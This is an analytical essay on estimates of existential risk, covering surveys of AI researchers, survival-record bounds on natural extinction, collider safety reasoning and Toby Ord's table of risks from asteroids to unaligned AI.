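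It is also odd that the mean rises from 9% in the first row to 16.2% in the second. The first question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, while the second allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds it, which should make a catastrophe less likely. Some respondents may have been thinking of a catastrophe from weaker AI, but the format is a more likely cause. The first question made people divide 100% among five outcomes, and the second asked only about the catastrophe.

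The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five respondents answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, for example, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as in the second row. Lowering the 55% to 25% would reduce the mean to about 10% without changing the median. The median describes the respondent in the middle, while the mean is the better summary for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. However, a single answer of 100% adds as much to the mean as twenty answers of 5%.

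The mean probability given to the worst outcome was 18% in Müller and Bostrom's poll, about 7% among both its Greek and its most-cited respondents, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. AI researchers in 2023 expected powerful AI sooner than they had a year before, but gave disaster a lower average probability.

Headlines in January 2024 reported these results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and the three direct questions include permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. In the terms used for Ord's estimates, the answers are closer to a probability of existential catastrophe than of extinction.

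*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published in 2018 at the same two conferences used for the 2016 survey. The median for an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its own survey in 2024, but in late 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

### Who answered

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have overstated researchers' concern. About 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply, and people who worry about AI have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about it.

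The surveyors tried to reduce nonresponse bias by paying respondents $50, sending at least four reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace replies that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. The 15% response rate was also higher than the 4% in a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

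The surveyors also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Zhang and colleagues had also found in 2019 that academics and less-cited authors were more likely to reply. But industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment in 2023, so correcting for their different response rates would change little. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and their median was higher, at 10%.

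Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few of them can have joined out of concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5%. Among those who had thought about it a lot, it was 9%. (The 2024 preprint has a more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of the second group and 34% of the first gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. Those shares would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,020 respondents who gave at least 10%, and leave almost none among the 970 or so people in between, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.)

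This makes it unlikely that the result came mainly from people strongly worried about AI, but the exact median is less certain than Grace suggests. About 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. With a response rate of 15%, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents shared that view, which is a modest difference in opinion. The median would be close to zero only if non-respondents were far less worried than the people who replied.

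### Building AI and forecasting it

Even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But they also argued that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and that the average of many forecasts usually beats a forecaster picked at random. Averaging does not remove an error that most respondents share, however, which was also a limitation of the 2008 survey.

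On many questions the respondents also disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, as the surveyors acknowledge. Of the 39 tasks respondents considered in 2023, they expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. They gave it an even chance of doing so within 27 years. On a similar question, a quarter of the experts on a 2025 panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

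AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought it would take AI most of a century or longer to replace them, and those surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier date. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

The chance of extinction depends on what companies and governments do as well as on the technology, so even perfect foresight about the technology would not be enough to estimate it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers may lack expertise in such matters, as well as general forecasting skill. Forecasters with good track records have given much lower figures.

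People also may not mean the small percentages they write down. In a separate study, members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not write 5%. No one has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate, either. AI Impacts' argument is persuasive for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on them.

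Grace defends the polls by arguing that policymakers have to act on somebody's guess about AI, and that people had often claimed that nobody working in the field was worried. Her defence does not depend on the polls being accurate. The claim that nobody was worried is false whatever the non-respondents think, because in the 2023 survey more than 1,500 published AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher.

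## Natural risk: what humanity's survival record can show

Natural risk is the risk of human extinction from causes humans did not create, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. To estimate it, FHI's researchers could use humanity's survival record as well as surveys of opinion. *Homo sapiens* has survived these dangers for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries.

If the risk of extinction had been 1% in every century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Unless humanity has been extremely lucky, natural risk must be far below 1% a century. This argument doesn't require a list of natural hazards. That is useful because scientists discovered many of them only in the last hundred years and may have missed others.

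It is harder to say how far below 1% the risk must be. Humanity would have had a 13.5% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at a risk of one in 1,000 per century, a 37% chance at one in 2,000, and an 82% chance at one in 10,000. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that natural risk should be lower than about one in 1,000 per century, but in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said one in 2,000. Humanity's survival is weak evidence for the lower limit, since a species facing that much risk would still last this long more than a third of the time.

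### From survival to an upper bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, made the standard explicit. They assumed that extinction has the same small probability, μ, in every year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species reasonably well. The chance of surviving *T* years is then:

(1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μT)

Since humanity did survive, the formula also measures how well each value of μ fits that fact, which statisticians call the likelihood of μ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a cut-off and rejected every μ with a likelihood below it. The highest remaining value is the upper bound:

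μ = ln(1 ÷ cut-off) ÷ *T*

With a cut-off of 10% and a record of 200,000 years, the upper bound on natural extinction risk is 2.3 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With a cut-off of one in a million, it is 13.8 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. The second bound is higher because it excludes only those rates that would have made humanity's survival extremely unlikely.

At rates this low, multiplying by 100 is accurate enough to turn yearly risk into risk per century.

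| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, 10% cut-off | Century bound, 10% cut-off | Century bound, one-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 430 |
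| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The 10% is the chance that a species whose risk was right at the bound would survive as long as humanity has. It is not the probability that the true risk is above the bound. The bound is also not a best guess, since a risk of nearly zero fits the record even better.

The lowest bound in the table is also the least secure. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several human species died out during those two million years, some of them probably because of *Homo sapiens*, the only one left now. When Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that total natural risk can't be much higher than about one in 10,000 a century, his figure was close to the bound for the genus. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* is consistent with a risk more than ten times as high.

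Other evidence fits the looser bounds. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. This is below all the bounds counted from the origin of *Homo sapiens* or the Neanderthal split, though above the 10% bound for the genus. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the last 541 million years. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound if each of them killed everyone. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

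### Only survivors can look back

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) warned in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence. If thousands of inhabited planets faced a high risk, most would lose their inhabitants, and everyone on the few that survived would see a past without such a catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds by adding a second event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past, and counting only histories in which that moment comes before extinction. They modelled it as a single step at a constant rate, a step that grows likelier with time, a series of steps, and a fixed delay. With the single constant-rate step, the bounds always less than double, however slow the step is, because in a very dangerous world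 the species that complete it before extinction are mostly those that do so quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the species that completed it would usually have about 1,000 years of history behind them, whereas humans have 200,000. The bounds fail only if the step almost always takes close to 200,000 years and practically never happens early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

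In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that the worry is mistaken and the simple calculation needs no correction. Thomas compares the worry to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, which would catch no small fish however many were in the pond. Human survival looks similar, since nobody could find a record of their own extinction. It differs, Thomas argues, because a species is much likelier to reach its 2,000th century if the risk is low, so getting that far is evidence of low risk. This disagreement makes little difference to the bounds in the table unless the fixed delay is realistic.

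In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered catastrophes that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet, and looked for evidence to which the worry did not apply. For most such catastrophes, they could point to the other planets in the solar system, which have not collapsed into black holes, and to very old stars, which are still shining. Vacuum decay was harder to assess because nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive to report it. In this hypothetical disaster, empty space drops into a lower energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

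For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a planet that late, and nearly all observers would live on older planets. They took an estimate of when habitable planets formed, weighted each date by the chance that its region had survived until then, and calculated how often an observer's planet would have formed as late as the Earth. The result was less than 5% of the time if disasters came more than once every 2.5 billion years on average, and less than 0.1% if they came more than once every 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore set an upper bound of one disaster per billion years, or 1 in 10 million a century.

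This is far below any bound in the table because it covers far fewer disasters. It excludes, for example, a supervolcanic eruption that killed every human but left bacteria alive.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a more basic problem. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he points out that the calculation assumes each planet is in danger from the Big Bang onwards, although an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the danger starts only when a planet forms, old and young planets have the same odds of lasting any given time, so we can't infer the danger from the Earth's age. This objection largely doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which could destroy the region where a planet was going to form. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date mainly for that case.

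### When the safety argument may be wrong

Tegmark and Bostrom were partly responding to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and a report for the Brookhaven laboratory in New York suggested that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as its collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided their bound on the natural risk by 1,000, which put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that the factor was only ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven analysis, which would make the bound one in 10 billion a year.

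Others gave much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at FHI's 2008 conference, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what such a number can mean. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs the probability overall. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the two are related by:

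P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

For the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion estimate, with one in 1,000 as both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the formula gives:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

If better physics cut the report's estimate from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total risk would fall by only about 0.1%. Lowering it much further would require making the argument more reliable, or showing that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

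The total depends heavily on the last of these probabilities, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for it. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be about 2 in a billion, only twice the reported risk. Their method shows that a tiny reported probability can't simply be accepted as the actual risk, but it doesn't supply a reliable replacement.

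They have better evidence for how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model of retractions in medical journals implied that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Arguments can also rest on faulty theories, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In other cases the theory is sound but the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

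Ord's later paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also contains a harmless slip. It says that a species facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction each year has a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but its formula gives about 1 in 500 million.

The Brookhaven collider shows how such errors affect a real assessment. One of its safety studies put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more of itself, below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would leave a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the reported risk. The collider had also been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored survivor bias. If Thomas is right, that gap was less serious than it seemed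 and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was the mistake, so experts misjudged part of the argument in either case.

For the LHC, Mangano and Steven Giddings built a stronger case from three arguments. First, any black holes should evaporate almost at once. Second, black holes that didn't evaporate could be dangerous in a collider yet harmless when created by cosmic rays only if they lost their electric charge quickly, and known physics suggests they couldn't. Third, if they did lose their charge quickly, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others, so the whole case is much less likely to fail than any single argument.

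Ord and colleagues still didn't think the collider's safety was settled. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety case in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that it was that low and no evidence that it was higher.

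One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had proposed ways it could end the world.

### Ancient survivors and modern civilisation

The same formula applies to the survival record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the record is a poor guide to modern conditions, and that if it is, natural risk is one in 1,000 per century. That possibility adds one in 10,000 to the risk per century, nearly as much as the lowest bound in the table.

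Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, argues that the record is a poor guide. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would not have affected hunter-gatherers, but today it could damage power networks and satellites. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. A deadly disease that might once have wiped out one isolated group and left no trace could now spread worldwide through air travel. Even a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could be dangerous if a nuclear-armed government mistook it for an attack.

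Ord thinks humanity has become harder to wipe out. He told Wiblin and colleagues that for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years people lived only in Africa, so a disaster on that one continent might have killed everyone. People now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have far better technology. He makes an exception for pandemics, which he does not count as natural risks because people may now be more likely to start and spread them.

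Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that the record still limits what a critic can plausibly claim. If natural disease now had a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the paper's loosest bound allows, and at least 870 times as dangerous as its tightest. Most of the risk would then come from human activity, which is a good reason to call it anthropogenic, although reclassifying the risk would not reduce it.

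Ord's reply is persuasive for extinction, since it is hard to see how a failed power grid could kill everyone on every continent. It is much less persuasive for the collapse of civilisation, which is also an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovers. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old. With the same 10% cut-off, that record gives an upper bound of about 2.3% a century for its worldwide collapse, 20 times the bound for the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Even this bound is optimistic, because for most of that time civilisation consisted of separate societies that could fail one at a time. Bostrom and Ord think survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, but Baum is less confident. The survival record can't show who is right, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

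### Why new technologies escape the bound

The record is too short to tell us much about dangers that humans have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If *T* is 81 and the cut-off is 10%, the upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from them is 2.8%, or 94% over a century. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but survival alone can't rule it out. For a technology that nobody has built yet, *T* is zero, so every value of μ fits the record equally well.

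Ord stresses in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that this doesn't prove the new risks are large. Someone who first learns about asteroids may be terrified, then calm down after considering that humanity has survived alongside them for 2,000 centuries. That record can't give the same reassurance about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. It helps a little, because some of what got people through past changes in climate may help them through future disasters. But if a technology lets a hundred times as many people attempt mass murder as before, the small number of past attempts is weak evidence about the future.

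Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropogenic extinction risk is probably greater than natural risk. One of their examples uses the lower of the odds of nuclear war that Kennedy gave during the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1 in 3. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction, the chance of extinction in 1962 alone was 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. They offer no evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. If it were 1 in 10,000, the risk in 1962 would fall below the loosest bound but still be more than twice the 1 in 87,000 that they consider a likely limit.

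## Toby Ord's table of risks

Humanity's survival record sets an upper limit on estimates of natural risk but is little help in estimating the dangers people have created. Ord relied on judgment for those and published the results in a table in *The Precipice*. Each row gives his estimate of the chance that one danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
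|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
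| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

"Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhausted resources and the loss of species. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers five risks: lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Aird explains these labels in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) and adds that he knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive as Ord's. The closest was the 2008 conference survey.

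### What Ord claims for the numbers

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep the table separate from the rest of the book. Where he describes a risk in detail, he gives figures that scientists would endorse, such as the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. The table gives his own best guesses, and he doesn't think his chapters compel readers to agree with them. He included them because he thought it "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book without making clear whether a "serious" risk meant one in ten or one in a million.

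Ord dates each catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last day people could have launched a deflection mission or started storing enough food. For climate change, it might be the year when a collapse in some later century becomes unavoidable. Ord could therefore count a world as a catastrophe even if everyone in it is alive and well in 2120, while a survey about extinction by 2100 would leave that world out.

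Ord warns in the caption that the estimates give only the right order of magnitude and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird was at first surprised that the factor was only 3. He accepts that asteroid researchers have relevant evidence and fairly well-established models, but thinks that for existential risks generally, even the order of magnitude may be in doubt.

Rounding alone can use up the whole allowance for error. Ord usually rounds to the nearest power of ten, which can change a number by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. Someone who estimated a risk at 1 in 350 would write 1 in 1,000, which is about a third of the original estimate.

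### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroids are the best-measured danger in the table. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They have also found about 95% of the roughly 920 between one and ten kilometres across. The chance that one of the largest will hit Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most 1 in 150 million in the next century because none of the known ones is on course to hit.

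That is far below the 1 in a million in the table, so nearly all of Ord's figure must come from somewhere else, perhaps from comets and smaller asteroids. Ten-kilometre comets hit the Earth about as often as asteroids of that size, but they come from the outer solar system and are much harder to detect in advance. *The Precipice* puts the chance of a hit by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across at about 1 in 120,000 for the next century. If one such impact in 25 ended humanity's prospects for good, these asteroids would contribute 1 in 3 million. Adding the comets brings the total to 1 in a million, if every large one would be fatal.

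The "one in 25" is an invented figure. Telescopes can't measure the real value, because it depends on whether people could feed themselves through years of darkness and cold. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even for asteroids, much is uncertain about what would happen after an impact or whether people could prevent one. He was surprised to learn that no existing deflection method would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. A ten-kilometre asteroid has a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre one.

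Ord's figure for supervolcanoes depends more on judgment. He puts the chance of an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at about 1 in 200 a century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 10,000, which implies that about 2% of such eruptions would be existential catastrophes. *Homo sapiens* has probably survived about ten of them. That record fits 2% very well, but it doesn't rule out 20%, because a species facing a 20% risk from each eruption would still survive ten of them about 11% of the time.

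Dennis Pamlin and Ord's colleague Armstrong had estimated several of the same risks in 2015. They counted extinction and permanent collapse but not lasting dystopias. The figures below come from Aird's database.

| Risk over 100 years | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 | Ord ÷ Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.00013% | 0.0001% | 0.8 |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
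| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 330 |

The two sets of estimates are close only for asteroids. Four of the five gaps are wider than Ord's factor of 3, and the widest is for a natural hazard with a geological record.

### Nuclear war

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a breakdown of his nuclear figure. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%:

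0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The 5% is a forecast about politics. The 2% depends mainly on nuclear winter, in which smoke rises into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, then darkens and cools the Earth and shortens the growing season. Ord had expected a higher number, but he lowered it largely because the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't think it would cause human extinction, although Carl Sagan had thought it could. Ord couldn't see why society would collapse in New Zealand, for example, which is an unlikely target with a mild coastal climate and plenty of fish.

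So most of the 2% comes from possibilities that nobody has worked out. A future arms race might produce ten or a hundred times as many warheads. Scientists may also have missed some effect, since nobody suggested nuclear winter until nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years.

Other estimates of the same risk are far from Ord's, in both directions. Aird's database includes a 2012 estimate by Luke Oman, co-author of a 2007 paper on nuclear winter. For a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, Oman put the chance of no human survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ord's 2% is 200 to 2,000 times as high. Some of that gap is justified, because Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and allows for larger arsenals.

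The database also has a model by David Denkenberger, who multiplied the yearly chance of nuclear war by the damage it would do to humanity's long-term prospects. He estimated the damage by surveying 31 researchers and got seven replies, including his own. His model implies an expected loss of 0.29% of humanity's future potential each year, or about 25% over a century. An adaptation by Sandberg, Ord's colleague at the institute, gives 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century. This is 50 times Ord's figure, but the model also includes wars that would damage humanity's future without destroying it.

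### Climate change

Ord had hoped to show that climate change, however terrible, could not be much of an existential risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this was one of the main things he changed his mind about while writing the book.

Ord began with the most extreme possibilities. A paper in *Nature* found that greenhouse gases alone can't set off a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away. Scientists are less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might bring 40°C of warming, but they think it's unlikely. Permafrost and the frozen methane on the sea floor each contain far more carbon than people have emitted. Scientists expect most of it to stay where it is or escape over many centuries, but Ord found no argument that firmly ruled out a faster release.

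Even with ordinary emissions, the amount of warming was uncertain. The standard estimate at the time was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a one in three chance that the true figure was outside that range. If people caused between one and two doublings, the warming could be anything from 1.5 to 9°C.

Ord did not conclude that any of this would cause extinction. He looked at models with up to about 20°C of warming and found that large areas would still be habitable, especially coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet. He couldn't see why civilisation would be impossible in those areas. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore comes mainly from the possibility that the models have missed something, because people may be changing the climate at an unprecedented rate.

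Allowing for the unknown is sensible, but this argument doesn't justify an allowance of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, mainly because a person designing a weapon may want to cause deaths. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host does not in itself help a germ spread.

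In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord considered who might create a dangerous pathogen. Scientists who make pathogens deadlier or more infectious for research add little to his total, because their creations are somewhat worse than wild strains but not thousands of times worse. Military programmes have far more resources and intend harm, though a government presumably doesn't want to infect its own people. Cults and terrorist groups that want to kill everybody are few and poorly equipped. Ord still expects small groups to account for more of the century's risk than states, because biological techniques spread so fast. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, he said, students could repeat the work of leading scientists about a year later. As thousands or millions more people become able to make a weapon, the chance grows that one of them will want to use it.

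Ord thought there were few safeguards against biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, had four staff and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's restaurant.

This is a good argument that the engineered risk is higher than the natural one, but it doesn't justify a factor of 300, and Ord offered no breakdown like the one for nuclear war. Secrecy is part of the problem. When asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he answered "Quite a lot." He also said that nobody should simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things in private. Outsiders therefore have no good way to check his figure.

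Some of Ord's colleagues had given much lower estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that the probability of human extinction from bioweapons may be extremely low. Apart from the 2008 survey, their highest estimate, for bioterrorism and biological warfare together, is about 0.019% a century, roughly 175 times lower than Ord's. Their models extrapolate from past attacks and existing laboratories, while Ord was guessing about technology that nobody has yet.

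James Fodor, who wrote a critical response to *The Precipice* in 2020, put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, according to Aird's database. Ord's estimate is about 17,000 times higher. Fodor got his figure by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
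| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Somebody makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

His estimate for the first step is so low because the pathogen would need an improbable set of properties. The deadliest disease that passes readily between people, one strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's population. A disease that lethal would probably make people ill quickly, and doctors could then isolate them. Its makers would also have to test it on large numbers of people without anyone noticing.

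Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously, since he gave them mainly to show how strongly he disagreed with Ord. Aird notes that Will Bradshaw disputed some of the inputs.

One weakness of this estimate is that the last two steps overlap with the first. Any pathogen that could kill everyone would already be good at getting past quarantine and medicine. But raising those two steps to 50% only raises the estimate to 0.005%, still more than 600 times below Ord's. For the estimate to reach his 1 in 30, each of the five steps would have to be about 51% likely, and Ord doesn't show that they are.

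Ord's better defence is that he and Fodor estimated different outcomes. Fodor estimated extinction alone, while Ord's figure includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which a disease could cause while killing far fewer people. Uncertainty about who is right also pulls the estimate towards Ord's higher number. A reader who gave Fodor's estimate a weight of 90% and Ord's 10% would get about 1 in 300. That is a tenth of Ord's figure but still three times his estimate for nuclear war, and on the published arguments it is at least as easy to defend as 1 in 30.

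### How the lines make one in six

Ord's eleven separate risks add up to 19.0%. If they are independent, they combine in the same way as the causes in the 2008 survey. Leaving out asteroids and exploding stars, which are too small to matter, the calculation is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9667² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 17.8%

That is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. The simple sum is 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five.

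The total risk depends on what each figure in the table means. If each is the chance that a particular danger will be the first to permanently destroy humanity's potential, the figures can be added to give 19%, because that can happen only once. If each is the chance that a danger would be enough to destroy that potential on its own, whatever else happened, the total is lower, because some futures are counted under more than one danger.

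The risks may also rise and fall together. Hostile governments and careless laboratories would increase almost every risk in the table. Suppose the next century is equally likely to be careful, with every risk at a tenth of Ord's figure, or reckless, with every risk at 1.9 times his figure. Each risk still averages Ord's figure. The total risk is 1.9% in the careful century and 32% in the reckless one, for an average of 17.0%.

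So even this strong a link lowers the independent total by less than one percentage point. In the most extreme case, every other catastrophe would strike only in futures where AI would also have caused one, and the total would be 10%. Given Ord's individual figures, the total must be between 10% and 19%.

Errors in the largest estimates affect the total much more. Unaligned AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks make up 98% of the sum, and the remaining seven risks contribute about 0.3 percentage points. Tripling the nuclear estimate would raise the total only from 17.8% to 18.0%. Dividing the AI estimate by 3 would lower the total to 12%, and multiplying it by 3 would raise the total to 36%, both within the margin of error Ord allows.

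The "unforeseen" and "other" lines together contribute 5.3 percentage points, more than a quarter of the sum, although the "unforeseen" line has no identified cause. Both estimates were higher than Aird had expected. If the five dangers in the "other" group share a risk of 2%, at least one of them must have a risk of 0.4% or more, which is four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. The table doesn't show which one, but Aird suggests dystopias and nanotechnology as possibilities.

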